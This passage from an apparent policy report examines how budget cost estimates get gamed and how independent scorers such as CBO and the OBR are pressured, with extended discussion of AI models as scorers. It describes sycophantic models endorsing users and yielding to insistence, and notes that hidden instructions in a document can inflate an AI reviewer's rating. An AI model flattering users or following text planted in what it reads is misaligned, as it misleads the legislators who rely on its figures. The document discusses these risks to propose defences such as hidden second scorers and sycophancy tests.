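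### Picking the draft with the luckiest error

The methods so far require a drafter who knows the rules, but the next one only requires submitting more than one draft. Suppose a sponsor has several drafts of a bill, each of which would actually cost $100 billion. The scorer is unbiased, but its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of $10 billion, so about two-thirds of them fall between $90 billion and $110 billion. The sponsor has every draft scored and introduces the one with the lowest score.

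| Drafts scored | Expected lowest score | True cost | Understatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $100 billion | $100 billion | none |
| 10 | $85 billion | $100 billion | $15 billion |
| 100 | $75 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion |
| 1,000 | $68 billion | $100 billion | $32 billion |

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 100 about 2.5, and the lowest of 1,000 about 3.2. The winning draft is the one whose cost the scorer underestimated most, and it is no cheaper than the others. Nobody has to intend this, and the sponsor may sincerely believe the staff have found a more efficient design.

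Real drafts also differ in cost, which makes searching partly worthwhile. Suppose the true costs vary with a standard deviation of $10 billion around $100 billion. The lowest-scoring of 100 drafts would score about $65 billion but actually cost about $82 billion. It would be $18 billion cheaper than the average draft, but its score would be $35 billion below average. A ban on comparing drafts would prevent this overstatement, but it would also lose the real saving.

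The calculation also assumes that the drafts' errors are independent. When a CBO analyst scores ten versions of a preschool bill, most of the error is probably common to all ten, because the analyst makes the same assumption about how many states will join. A sponsor can't exploit that shared error by choosing among drafts. If half of the variance is shared, the lowest of 100 scores would average $82 billion instead of $75 billion. CBO's analysts also have time to score only a few versions of most bills.

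An AI advisor removes that second protection and may weaken the first. Some of the variation between its scores will come from the randomness of individual runs, which the operator can reduce by averaging. If randomness accounted for the whole $10 billion, averaging 25 runs per draft would cut the error to $2 billion, and the lowest of 100 scores would be about $95 billion. But averaging doesn't help if the model consistently gives lower estimates when a bill says "partnership" instead of "subsidy".

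Drafters will also learn from each score. They can keep the changes that lowered it and try more like them, which finds the scorer's weak points much faster than submitting versions at random. If an AI system does the drafting, it may settle on an odd combination of dates, definitions and phrases without anyone on the staff understanding why it scores well.

A single bad estimate cannot show that a proposal was written to beat the scorer. CBO had expected the drug-pricing provisions of the 2022 reconciliation law, together with its redesign of Medicare's drug benefit, to reduce deficits. It now projects that they will increase deficits through 2031, partly because people used more prescription drugs than it had anticipated. This looks like an ordinary forecasting error, but an error that drafters had found by trying many versions of a bill could look the same. Evidence would appear only in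 a comparison of many laws, if those that had gone through more drafts exceeded their cost estimates by more.

### Scores as targets

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The drafts above are an example, because a scorer that is unbiased on bills in general becomes biased on the bills that sponsors choose to introduce, even though the scorer has not changed.

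If a developer tests an AI advisor on 500 old bills and finds no bias, the advisor may still not be ready for use, because the people who wrote those bills were not trying to get a favorable score from it. Its errors on bills drafted with its help could be much larger and nearly all in one direction.

The operator should therefore also pay a few experienced drafters to try to lower a bill's score without lowering its cost. They could start with the school meals bill, which adds $5 billion to the deficit over ten years. If they delay the extra meals until year four but start the cargo fee immediately, spending rises by $14 billion, the fee raises $15 billion, and the bill appears to reduce the deficit by $1 billion. But from year four on, the meals still cost $0.5 billion a year more than the fee raises. A system that reports the $1 billion saving without this continuing shortfall fails the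 test, even though its arithmetic is correct.

Computer scientists study a related problem called strategic classification. A designer announces a rule for sorting applicants, and the applicants change the traits it uses when a better result is worth the effort or expense. Some of these changes are real improvements, as when a person pays off a debt to get a loan and becomes a safer borrower. Opening extra accounts because the formula rewards them raises the score without making the borrower any safer.

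Moving a bill's start date is often easier for its sponsor than cutting a benefit, which loses votes, so sponsors will usually try the date first. Lowering the limit on a bill's cost is a poor response. Suppose Congress wants to stop bills costing more than $100 billion, learns that gimmicks typically hide $15 billion, and lowers the limit to $85 billion. A $100 billion bill with the usual gimmick still passes, but a $90 billion bill without one fails, which gives its sponsor a reason to use the gimmick too. It is better to score something a sponsor cannot change without changing the policy, such as the bill's cost in a typical year once it is fully running.

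### AI on the drafting side

House Republicans have already built an AI system to help bills pass a procedural test, the Byrd Rule. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, the largest conservative group in the House, published *Making the American Dream Affordable Again*, a plan for a second reconciliation bill. The plan mentions an AI tool "trained on thousands of Byrd Rule documents" that would write compliant text and anticipate Democratic challenges. House Budget Committee chairman Jodey Arrington called the tool the "Byrd Bot", according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026).

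In 2025 the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advised that several Republican provisions broke the Byrd rule. Arrington told the Deseret News (2026) that the tool would use historical data to study why provisions had failed and predict which wording had a better chance. He acknowledged that "the human element" could not be modelled completely. Jim McGovern, a senior Democrat, found it strange that Republicans needed AI to follow the Senate's rules.

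Writing a bill to follow a rule is legitimate, and the tool does not estimate costs. But the plan shows how easily a regulatory aim can be written to comply with the Byrd rule. It turns several such aims into charges, which gives them the budget effect the rule requires. One proposal, scored as raising $4.4 billion in new revenue, would impose fees on lawsuits that challenge federal decisions under environmental procedure laws. Another would charge states that apply to set stricter vehicle and air pollution standards than the federal ones. Both are presumably meant mainly to discourage the lawsuits and the applications.

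It is too early to judge whether the Byrd Bot works. Roll Call's *Partisan blame game falls on the Senate parliamentarian … again* (2026) reported in June that MacDonough had advised against a provision in a later Republican package, which gave the Secret Service $1 billion connected with a new White House ballroom. It is unclear whether the drafters had used the Byrd Bot on it. Members of the study committee were still consulting human experts. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Group Convenes Budget Experts on Third Reconciliation Bill* (2026) reported that they met the heads of CBO and of the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff the same month to discuss options for another bill.

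Someone could build a similar tool to predict scores. CBO publishes hundreds of cost estimates a year, and a drafter could use a model trained on them to predict which version of a clause is likely to score best before anyone at CBO sees it. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in the summer of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so many congressional offices already have the basic tools. Even imperfect predictions would let a sponsor discard 990 of 1,000 drafts and send only the ten most promising to CBO. A human scoring office would then face part of the selection problem even if it used no AI itself.

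The study committee's plan also suggests that the Senate accept scores from the White House budget office to avoid delays at CBO. Senators of both parties have made similar suggestions before, when they thought another scorer would be faster or more favorable. Picking the scorer with the lowest estimate games the process in the same way as picking the draft with the lowest score, and it becomes easier when anyone can have a dozen AI models score one bill in an afternoon.

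A proposal's wording can itself sway an AI scorer. Researchers have found that hidden instructions in a document can raise an AI reviewer's rating of it, and so can visible features such as a confident tone or appeals to authority. Hidden text would be risky in a bill because opponents read bills closely, but persuasive text is already normal. Bills often begin with findings about how much good they will do, and sponsors send supporting memos. A CBO analyst knows to discount a finding that a programme will pay for itself, but a model may give it some weight. The operator should therefore remove titles, findings and memos before scoring, then check whether putting them back changes the result.

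### Defences and their costs

Congress has written rules against some gimmicks. The PAYGO law gives no credit for delaying spending from year ten to year eleven, or for bringing revenue forward from year eleven to year ten. It doesn't cover moving spending cuts forward, which is how the 2015 law got its $5 billion from Medicare. Senators can also object to bills that would raise deficits by $5 billion or more in the decades after the window. But that rule comes from a budget resolution, so a simple majority can repeal it with another resolution.

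The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget suggests a final-year test, under which a bill could not increase the deficit in year ten. This would catch the policy that starts in year four, because in year ten it costs $20 billion and its offset raises only $14 billion. The test is also fair to a programme with a practical reason to start late, since the sponsor only has to cover the cost of a full year. But a policy that expires in year three would pass easily, and so would CLASS, which CBO expected to bring in $6.8 billion more than it cost in 2019, the last year of its window. Catching CLASS requires a different rule, such as the PAYGO exclusion that kept its premiums from paying for anything else.

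For savings like those from the rebate rule, the National Taxpayers Union proposes reducing the credit each time Congress postpones the same regulation, until it reaches zero. Alternatively, the Budget Committees could tell CBO to assume that the regulation will never take effect. There is a precedent for this. CBO's baseline included half of a nuclear waste fee that the government had stopped collecting, and the House committee told CBO to leave the fee out when scoring a nuclear waste bill. The first option is safer because a committee that can remove a phantom saving from the baseline can also remove a real cost.

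Written rules are easy to apply and the same for everyone, and an AI advisor could check every draft against them. But drafters can also read the rules and will look for gaps in them.

Human judgement can deal with a trick that no rule anticipated. The president's budget for 2019 claimed that reducing improper payments would save almost $140 billion over ten years. CBO had scored a similar proposal the year before as saving nothing, because the administration had not explained how it would reduce the payments. But judgement is slow, and a sponsor who is denied credit for savings will complain that the scorer is biased or inconsistent. It also exposes the scorer to pressure from anyone who wants an exception.

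It would be sensible for the AI system to flag suspicious features and for a person to decide what to do about them. For each bill, the system could list every start and expiry date, the cost in year ten, any fee collected before the related benefit begins, and any saving from cancelling a programme that has not begun. Much of this is clerical work that others can check. The person could then ask the sponsor why a meals programme, for example, starts in year four, and judge the answer.

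Limiting the number of queries addresses the selection problem directly, but the limit has to be very tight. Cutting drafts from 1,000 to 100 reduces the understatement only from $32 billion to $25 billion. A limit of ten still leaves an understatement of $15 billion, and a limit of two leaves nearly $6 billion. Such limits would make an AI advisor much less useful, especially for new members and small parties who have no other source of estimates. Well-funded sponsors could get around them by borrowing colleagues' accounts or practising on a similar model elsewhere.

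It would be better to allow many queries and record them. A sponsor who introduces a bill would have to publish how many versions the system had scored and the range of the results. If a score of $75 billion was the lowest of 100, readers would know and could treat it with suspicion. Some drafters might stop testing ideas that could embarrass them, so the published record should include the scores but not the text of abandoned drafts.

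As a last defence, the operator can score the final text with a separate system that drafters never see. Drafters can use the first AI advisor as often as they like, but only the second system's score counts. If the two systems' errors are independent, the second system's expected score for the winning draft is the true $100 billion. The operator should not average the two scores, because averaging the first system's $75 billion with $100 billion gives a figure that is still $12.5 billion too low.

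A second scoring system costs little to run but is hard to keep separate from the first. Two models trained on similar data may share the weakness that the drafters found, in which case the second score will also be too low. Keeping the second system secret also works only for a time. If sponsors may revise a bill after seeing the second score, they can start searching for weaknesses in that system too. Even if they can't revise, they will learn how it scores after enough bills, so the operator would have to replace it regularly.

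Secrecy also creates a political problem, because a legislator whose bill fails because of the hidden second system will reasonably ask how it reached its figure. The operator should publish that system's assumptions and calculations along with its score, and give the sponsor a chance to point out errors of fact. Each publication reveals part of the method, which is another reason to replace the system.

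A gap between the two scores on a single bill does not prove gaming either. With the errors in this example, a bill that nobody had tried to game would score at least $25 billion higher on the second system about 4 percent of the time. Over 50 bills, though, chance alone would typically move the average gap by only about $2 billion in either direction, so an average gap of $15 billion would be strong evidence that drafters were exploiting the first system, or that one of the two was biased from the start. To tell which, the operator could run both systems on old bills that neither had helped to write.

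## Keeping the scorer independent

For a politician who dislikes a score, redrafting the bill can be harder than silencing the scorer, cutting its budget, withholding information from it, going ahead without it or replacing the person in charge. Politicians have tried all of these since 2003, and the laws meant to protect scorers often failed to cover the method they used.

### An actuary under orders

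Richard Foster, Medicare's chief actuary, had unusually strong legal protection for a civil servant. A 1997 law required him to follow professional standards of actuarial independence and allowed him to be removed only for cause. In 2003, while Congress was debating the Medicare drug benefit, members and their staff asked him for cost estimates. Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare agency, forbade him to answer without permission.

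The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, later gave a legal opinion on the affair in *Department of Health and Human Services—Chief Actuary's Communications with Congress* (2004). In June 2003 Scully's assistant told Foster not to respond to the House tax committee and warned that "the consequences of insubordination are extremely severe". Scully told a Democratic aide that he would fire Foster "so fast his head would spin". Scully did not object to Foster's methods. Foster sent similar analyses to the White House budget office, but Congress did not receive them.

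President George W. Bush was meanwhile promising that the benefit would cost no more than $400 billion over ten years, and several conservative Republicans were wavering over the price. After Congress passed the bill, the administration published an estimate of $534 billion, according to California Healthline's *HHS Will Not Release Medicare Chief Actuary Foster’s Cost Estimates for Law*. CBO's director stood by his office's estimate of $395 billion. The benefit eventually cost less than either figure, so Foster's estimate was no better than CBO's, but Congress voted without knowing that the government's own actuary disagreed with CBO.

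The health department's inspector general found no crime. *Statement of Dara Corrigan* reported that the actuary had no legal authority to give Congress information on his own, because the agency's head had the final say. GAO concluded that the department could not lawfully pay Scully's salary, because Congress bars paying any official who stops another from communicating with it. By then Scully had left the government. Foster kept his job throughout, but his protection from dismissal did little to help Congress because he had no right to publish.

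### Ten million forints

Hungary's Fiscal Council lost its staff and funding within two years of starting work. Parliament had unanimously elected George Kopits as its first chair in 2009, according to the Wilson Center's *George Kopits*. In November 2010 the council criticised the government's draft budget for not showing how the main figures followed from its economic assumptions, MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported. Kopits also pointed out an anomaly in Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's plans for temporary "crisis taxes".

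Hungary's government cut the Fiscal Council's budget from 835 million forints to 10 million (about $49,000), according to WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*. Orbán's party then replaced the council, which had employed several dozen analysts, with a new board that included the heads of the central bank and the state audit office. Kopits resigned, citing an "evident cessation of trust", according to AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns*.

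Formally, the new council is more powerful than the old one, because the constitution requires its consent before a budget goes to parliament. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* quotes the European Union's complaint that this amounts to a veto over elected legislators. But a veto is a poor substitute for analysts, because voters learn more when an office can explain what is wrong with a budget than when it can only block it.

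Threatening to cut an office's budget may influence it even if the cut never happens. In 2025, House members tried to cut GAO's funding nearly in half and to stop it from suing over impounded money without Congress's approval, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama*. The attempt failed, and CBO's request for 2027 was a routine $76.3 million, up 2 percent. But CBO has to ask Congress for money every year, and its director will have noticed what nearly happened to GAO.

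### Withholding data and going ahead without a forecast

Britain's OBR has a legal right to any government information it reasonably needs, but it depends on departments to exercise that right. Robert Chote, its first chair, said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that his forecasts drew on the equivalent of 125 full-time officials elsewhere in government. In 2024 the OBR found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets before that year's March forecast. The OBR can't easily enforce its right to information when it doesn't know what is missing. It has since gained the power to replace the government's spending plans with figures it finds more realistic.

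CBO's difficulty is mostly timing. Brady (2025), in *25 Reforms For Enhancing Transparency and Accountability at the Congressional Budget Office*, explains that CBO does not receive the White House budget office's technical data until the president's budget is public. A House bill would have set a 1 February deadline. Chote thinks offices that only check a government's forecast face worse disputes over data than offices that produce the official forecast, probably because a government that needs the forecast has a reason to cooperate.

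In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and long-term government bonds lost value so fast that pension funds had to sell them to raise cash. The Bank of England promised to buy up to £65 billion of bonds. Within a month Kwarteng had lost his job, his successor had reversed most of the cuts and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had announced her resignation.

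Nobody can say how much of this was due to the missing forecast. Large tax cuts without matching savings would have worried lenders anyway, interest rates were rising worldwide, and the pension funds had borrowed too much. But the omission probably made things worse, since it suggested the government did not want to see the result. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions reduce government borrowing costs.

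The next government passed a law known as the fiscal lock. If ministers announce permanent measures worth at least 1 percent of GDP in a year without asking for an assessment, the OBR must produce one anyway. This closes the gap that Kwarteng used, but a government could still ignore the assessment.

### Richard Hughes and Jonathan Haskel

In the autumn of 2025, the OBR had to stay silent before the Budget while newspapers printed stories about its forecast. Some suggested that it had changed the dates it used to measure interest rates to help the government, or had found extra money at the last minute. David Miles, a member of its governing committee, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the OBR had chosen those dates in July and never moved them. Its officials had complained to the Treasury about the leaks. After the Budget, with the Treasury's agreement, they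 published earlier rounds of the forecast that they normally keep private.

The letter caused a second dispute by showing that on 31 October the OBR had expected the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, to meet her main rule by about £4 billion before any new measures. Reeves had spent early November warning of hard choices, so opponents accused her of misleading the public. Miles disagreed, because the £4 billion left out about £7 billion for welfare decisions the government had already reversed, and Reeves wanted a larger margin in any case. The BBC's *Reeves did not mislead on challenges facing UK ahead of Budget* reported that he also denied the OBR was "at war" with the Treasury.

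Miles was speaking the day after the OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned over a separate matter. On 26 November outsiders had opened the OBR's report online before Reeves delivered the Budget. The OBR's *Annual report* attributes the early access to a misconfigured website. Hughes took responsibility, and there is no good evidence that ministers forced him out over his forecasts. The OBR had to publish its next forecast, in March 2026, through the Treasury while it repaired its own system. MPs accepted an assurance that the Treasury would not interfere with the contents, but a watchdog should not have to rely on the body it scrutinises to publish its reports.

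Under the 2011 law, the chancellor needs the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair. The law sets no deadline for filling the post, and the Treasury took more than six months to nominate anyone. One MP questioned whether the office met its legal definition without a chair. Reeves eventually chose Jonathan Haskel, an economics professor at Imperial College London and a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee. The Treasury Committee consented in July 2026, but warned in *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) that, after such a delay, future committees could ignore a request to hurry. Reeves has since left the Treasury, and Haskel was in post when her successor, John Healey, presented the October Budget (Alencar, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*, 2026).

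### A resolution to remove Phillip Swagel

CBO's director has less protection. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, by custom the majority party's most senior senator, appoint the director after the chairs of the two Budget Committees recommend a candidate. A party that controls both chambers does not need the other's agreement. Phillip Swagel, an economist who had served in the George W. Bush administration, needed support from both parties because each controlled one chamber when he took office in June 2019 and when he was reappointed in 2023. A Republican Speaker and a Democratic president pro tempore gave him that second term, as the House Budget Committee's *Phillip Swagel Reappointed as Director of Congressional Budget Office* (2023) announced.

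Either chamber can dismiss the director by a simple resolution, without giving a reason. On 15 January 2026, a House member introduced such a resolution, H. Res. 1006, against the director, Phillip Swagel. A bill introduced the same day would rename his agency the "China Budget Office" (Congressional Record index, govinfo). Swagel was still director in October, when he said that economic growth alone was unlikely to stabilise the national debt (Rhodes 2026, *Phillip Swagel says 5%-6% growth needed to stabilize debt*). He called the alternatives, changes to taxes and spending, "inherently political choices" (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*).

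Swagel's term ends on 3 January 2027. He could stay on after that, as his predecessor, Keith Hall, did for five months. But a director who serves from week to week is in a weak position if the majority wants a particular score.

### Whether the scorers are biased

Critics on the right accuse CBO of favouring Democratic bills. Open the Books, a group that campaigns for transparency in government spending, makes this argument in *Scoring the Score Keepers* (2026). The group concedes that CBO's routine forecasts are fairly accurate but argues that CBO underestimates the cost of large spending programmes and overestimates the revenue lost to tax cuts.

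Its biggest example is the 2010 health law. CBO first estimated that the coverage provisions would cost $788 billion through 2019, and two years later its estimate through 2022 was $1.76 trillion. Most of the coverage began only in 2014, so the second estimate includes three more years of full costs, as Open the Books acknowledges. The second estimate is also a gross cost, while the first subtracts related revenue and savings. The increase is therefore weak evidence about CBO's accuracy.

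Other figures from Open the Books allow a fairer comparison, because they set CBO's 2014 projections beside roughly a decade of actual spending.

| Part of the health law | CBO's 2014 projection | Actual cost, 2014–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsidies for private insurance and a related state programme | nearly $1 trillion | $694 billion |
| Expansion of Medicaid | $802 billion | $873 billion |
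| Total | about $1.8 trillion | about $1.6 trillion |

On these numbers, CBO overestimated the cost of the Democrats' most important law. The group has a better case on the 2022 reconciliation law, which CBO expected to reduce deficits by $238 billion. By 2024, according to Open the Books, the expected effect was a $300 billion increase. CBO also raised its estimate for the 2009 stimulus from $787 billion to nearly $840 billion. But a few laws selected by a critic can't establish a pattern.

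CBO's baseline errors show no obvious partisan slant. Its revenue projections for the coming year were too high about as often as too low between 1983 and 2024. It overestimated spending about three-quarters of the time after 1993, which counts against the claim that it hides the cost of government. From 1992 to 2023, its deficit errors were similar in size and direction to those of the White House budget office, although averaging over presidents of both parties could conceal opposite errors under each party. But baseline errors are weak evidence of errors in scores, and too few laws have usable outcomes to compare how accurately CBO scores the two parties' bills.

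Critics on the left tend to object to the rules or the models more than to the staff. Sarin, for example, objects to short budget windows. In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the OBR underrates public investment because it misses the private investment that follows. Hughes told the Treasury Committee that the OBR had assumed, based on published studies, that each pound of public investment would bring an extra 30p of private investment. The OBR also tested a £2 increase and a 50p decrease in private investment per pound. That range is wide enough for both sides to think the central figure is biased.

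Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that British fiscal policy has been worse since the OBR began work in 2010. Chancellors base decisions on the small gap between a five-year forecast and a target, and the gap moves at random. They usually respond by cutting or restoring investment, which is wasteful. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, replied in the committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) that very thin margins are the chancellor's decision, "not overreach by the OBR". She is right about who is responsible, but if several chancellors in a row misuse the same number, the arrangement around it needs to change too.

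The OBR's record partly supports its original purpose. Hughes said its forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the Treasury's for the first three years ahead, but less accurate for years four and five. In recent years, the whole error in borrowing forecasts four and five years ahead came from departmental spending being higher than planned, because the OBR had to assume that governments would keep to their plans. An outsider could easily mistake the effect of that requirement for optimistic bias.

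Chote described a quieter form of pressure, which came from one-sided evidence. Before each Budget, Treasury officials submitted papers to argue that planned measures would help the economy. In ten years, he did not think he had seen them report that an earlier policy had disappointed. A scorer can judge each paper fairly and still drift in the government's favour if all the papers support the government's policies. After Hughes set out how the OBR would count measures' effects on the economy, it received so many proposals that it set a minimum size of 0.1 percent of GDP. Only 6 of the 19 measures it had been counting met that minimum.

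### Who controls an AI advisor

The same methods work on an AI advisor, but several people can use them, and often nobody outside would know.

| Method | Who can use it | What they would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | Developer or buyer | Retrain the model, retire it or switch to a competitor's |
| Budget | Buyer | Pay for fewer runs, a weaker model or no outside testing |
| Data | Agency that runs it | Choose which records and forecasts the system can read |
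| Suppression | Agency that runs it | Score a bill privately and release only a result it likes |
| Bypassing | Any user | Ask another model |

The developer can also change how the scorer reasons, a power no finance minister has over a human scorer. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts. People noticed that change because the answers were bizarre. An instruction that lowered the estimated cost of every tax cut by 5 percent would be much harder to spot.

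The US government has begun to treat a developer's influence over its AI models as a danger. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

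The dispute was about defence, but a treasury could have the same worry about a model that scores its budget. Withdrawing government business from the developer could be as harmful as the risk it is meant to address, because a developer that loses business for resisting one demand may be less willing to resist the next. That demand could be about how its model estimates the government's tax plans.

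US procurement rules already require language models to be neutral. President Donald Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be nonpartisan and not favour "ideological dogmas", which the order says include diversity, equity and inclusion. Guidance issued in December 2025 makes compliance a contract term and calls for vendors to provide documentation and a way for users to report problems.

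Truthfulness and stated uncertainty are sensible requirements for any scorer, but the difficulty is who decides whether a model meets them. The guidance comes from the White House budget office, whose monopoly on budget figures led Congress to create CBO. An administration could call a model biased because its estimates were unwelcome, much as a House member can move to dismiss CBO's director. The order binds only executive agencies, so Congress could set the standard for its own advisor, preferably with both parties choosing the tests.

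### Political lean and agreeable answers

There is some evidence that the models themselves lean politically. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents, including many Democrats, thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant.

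In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave AI models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checked whether the two answers were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Still, the spread suggests that even-handedness depends heavily on which model a government chooses.

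Neither test involved estimating what a bill would cost. A model can describe both parties' health plans with equal respect and still assume that more people will enrol in one of them. A model that sounds left-wing in conversation could still do the budget arithmetic correctly.

A bigger worry for a scorer is that models tend to agree with whoever is asking. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable, and partly blamed its use of users' approval as a training signal.

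This would help whichever side uses the advisor most, usually the government. Chote's officials brought only good news, but he could ask for the bad news or question what they brought. An agreeable model might accept each favourable paper and lower its estimate a little every time. The effect would not look partisan in testing because the model would do the same for the opposition.

An operator can test for this by arguing with the system. Once it has correctly scored the school meals bill as adding $5 billion to the deficit, the tester insists that the real figure is zero and gives no reason. The score should not change, and a system that changes it is unfit to advise a minister. The tester then points out a real mistake, such as a year of cargo fees counted twice, and the score should change by exactly that amount. A system that doesn't correct the mistake is only being stubborn.

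### Which protections carry over

A published mandate is the easiest safeguard to apply to an AI advisor. The OBR works under a public charter, and a published system prompt with a record of every change would serve the same purpose. To match a fixed term, the legislature could adopt one version of a model for a whole session and allow early replacement only if both parties' leaders agree. Its contract could also require the developer to give notice before altering or retiring the model, much as Britain requires that the OBR get ten weeks' notice of a Budget.

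Foster's case shows why the advisor's results need protection as well. The operator should store every official score where the agency that requested it cannot delete it, and release the score to all parties before a vote on the bill. Agencies could still draft in private, but they could no longer show an analysis to the White House while keeping it from Congress, as Scully did.

Protection from dismissal is much harder to copy for an AI scorer. Removing Swagel mid-term would be public, and his opponents would have to defend it. Replacing a model is routine, and a government that wants a friendlier scorer can truthfully say that it is upgrading to a better one. The operator should therefore run the old and new models on the same set of past bills and publish the differences before switching. The opposition could then object if the new model estimates lower costs for the government's bills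 and higher costs for everyone else's.

There is no AI equivalent yet of a scorer who resigns or testifies. Kopits said publicly why he was leaving, and Foster told a congressional committee what his superiors had ordered. A model may refuse an improper instruction, but the people who gave it can often reword the instruction, retrain the model or buy another. A committee also cannot rely on the model to reveal what pressure its operator applied, because the model may never have seen the evidence. So a person still has to be in charge of the advisor. That person needs a fixed term, a right to publish and protection from dismissal without the legislature's consent. They also need access to the logs, or they will know no more about the pressure than the committee does.

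## Checking a score from outside: open models and rival estimates

A scorer with a secure job can publish an unwelcome estimate, but the estimate may still be wrong. To check it, outsiders need to know how the scorer reached it, and an office's promise of transparency may cover much less than that.

### Explaining, publishing and reproducing

An office explains a score when it states the assumptions and reasons behind it. It publishes its code when it lets anyone read the program that calculated the score. Outsiders reproduce the score when they run that program on the same data and get the same number. In the school meals example, the office might explain that the cargo fee will raise $1.5 billion a year because few ships will switch to foreign ports. The code would show how the analyst calculated revenue from shipments, but outsiders would also need the shipping records to reproduce the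 figure.

CBO explains its estimates well. Many of them include a section on assumptions, methods and data. CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026) reports that it released 51 data files in 2025 and answered 37 written questions from members of Congress after hearings. Even a short explanation can narrow a disagreement. In a podcast interview with Hartley (2025), CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said that CBO had estimated a higher cost for the child-care provisions of Build Back Better than the Biden White House had because it expected more families to use them. Members could then argue about how many families would sign up, a question with evidence on both sides.

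Scoring offices sometimes explain their methods too late to affect a vote. CBO used new methods to estimate how the 2025 tax and spending law would affect the economy, but it did not publish the paper describing them until February 2026, seven months after the president signed the law.

CBO has quickly increased the amount of code it publishes. By April 2026 it had 25 public collections of code on the code-sharing website GitHub, up from six the previous summer, according to Liberty Lens Econ's *A Good Start* (2026). Liberty Lens Econ is a newsletter by Joshua Rauh, an economist at the Hoover Institution, and several colleagues, who have pressed the scorers to open their models. In February, CBO released code for ten models within eight days, including models of tariffs, the Social Security trust funds and repair delays on Navy ships. Swagel had blamed the earlier slow pace on the work of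 scoring the 2025 law, which is plausible because the analysts who write the models also score the bills.

Rauh and his colleagues welcomed the release but pointed out that CBO had published only parts of a much larger system. An outsider can now run the tariff model, for instance, but can't follow its results through CBO's budget projections and economic feedback to a final score.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) falls shortest on reproducibility. When asked whether outsiders could replicate its results, it gave three examples, none of which was the score of a bill: the main estimates in a 2019 report on financial regulation, its projections of private health insurance premiums, and its reviews of its own accuracy.

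### Data that CBO cannot share

Many of CBO's models use tax returns, health records or business information that the law forbids it to disclose. Sometimes CBO can't publish the model even if it withholds the data. Suppose it projects spending on a drug by multiplying the expected number of doses by a price that the manufacturer disclosed in confidence. If CBO published the formula, the number of doses and the projected spending, anyone could divide the spending by the number of doses to recover the price.

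A 2024 law made it easier for CBO to obtain data from other agencies but requires CBO to keep the data as confidential as those agencies do. CBO suggests that Congress could give independent researchers their own legal access to tax data and similar records. This would probably help real replication more than releasing more code, though only for the few researchers who qualified.

Other parts of an estimate aren't in any computer program. When the federal government cuts its share of Medicaid spending, the savings depend on how each state responds. Swagel told Hartley that CBO talks to the states and then uses its judgment, with "no model in the mathematical sense". CBO can describe that judgment, but outsiders can't run it as they could a computer model.

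The CBO Show Your Work Act would require CBO to publish far more than it does now. Representative Warren Davidson and Senator Mike Lee have introduced versions of it regularly since 2017. According to Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), the current House bill would make CBO publish every model it uses for estimates and enough detail about each estimate for outsiders to replicate it. For legally protected data, CBO would list the variables instead. The House sent the bill to its Budget Committee in January 2025, and no further action is recorded.

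In 2019, Lee's *Make CBO Show Their Work* called CBO's method a "black box" that even Congress may not open. That is less true now. Swagel says he agrees with the bill's purpose but doubts that CBO can make its work replicable "in a broad way". Requiring CBO to document every cost estimate would take a great deal of time from scoring. Liberty Lens Econ suggests starting with CBO's regular reports and with bills whose effects exceed about 0.1 percent of GDP in a year, or roughly $30 billion. That plan is better than the bill because it covers the laws most worth checking and leaves out hundreds of small ones.

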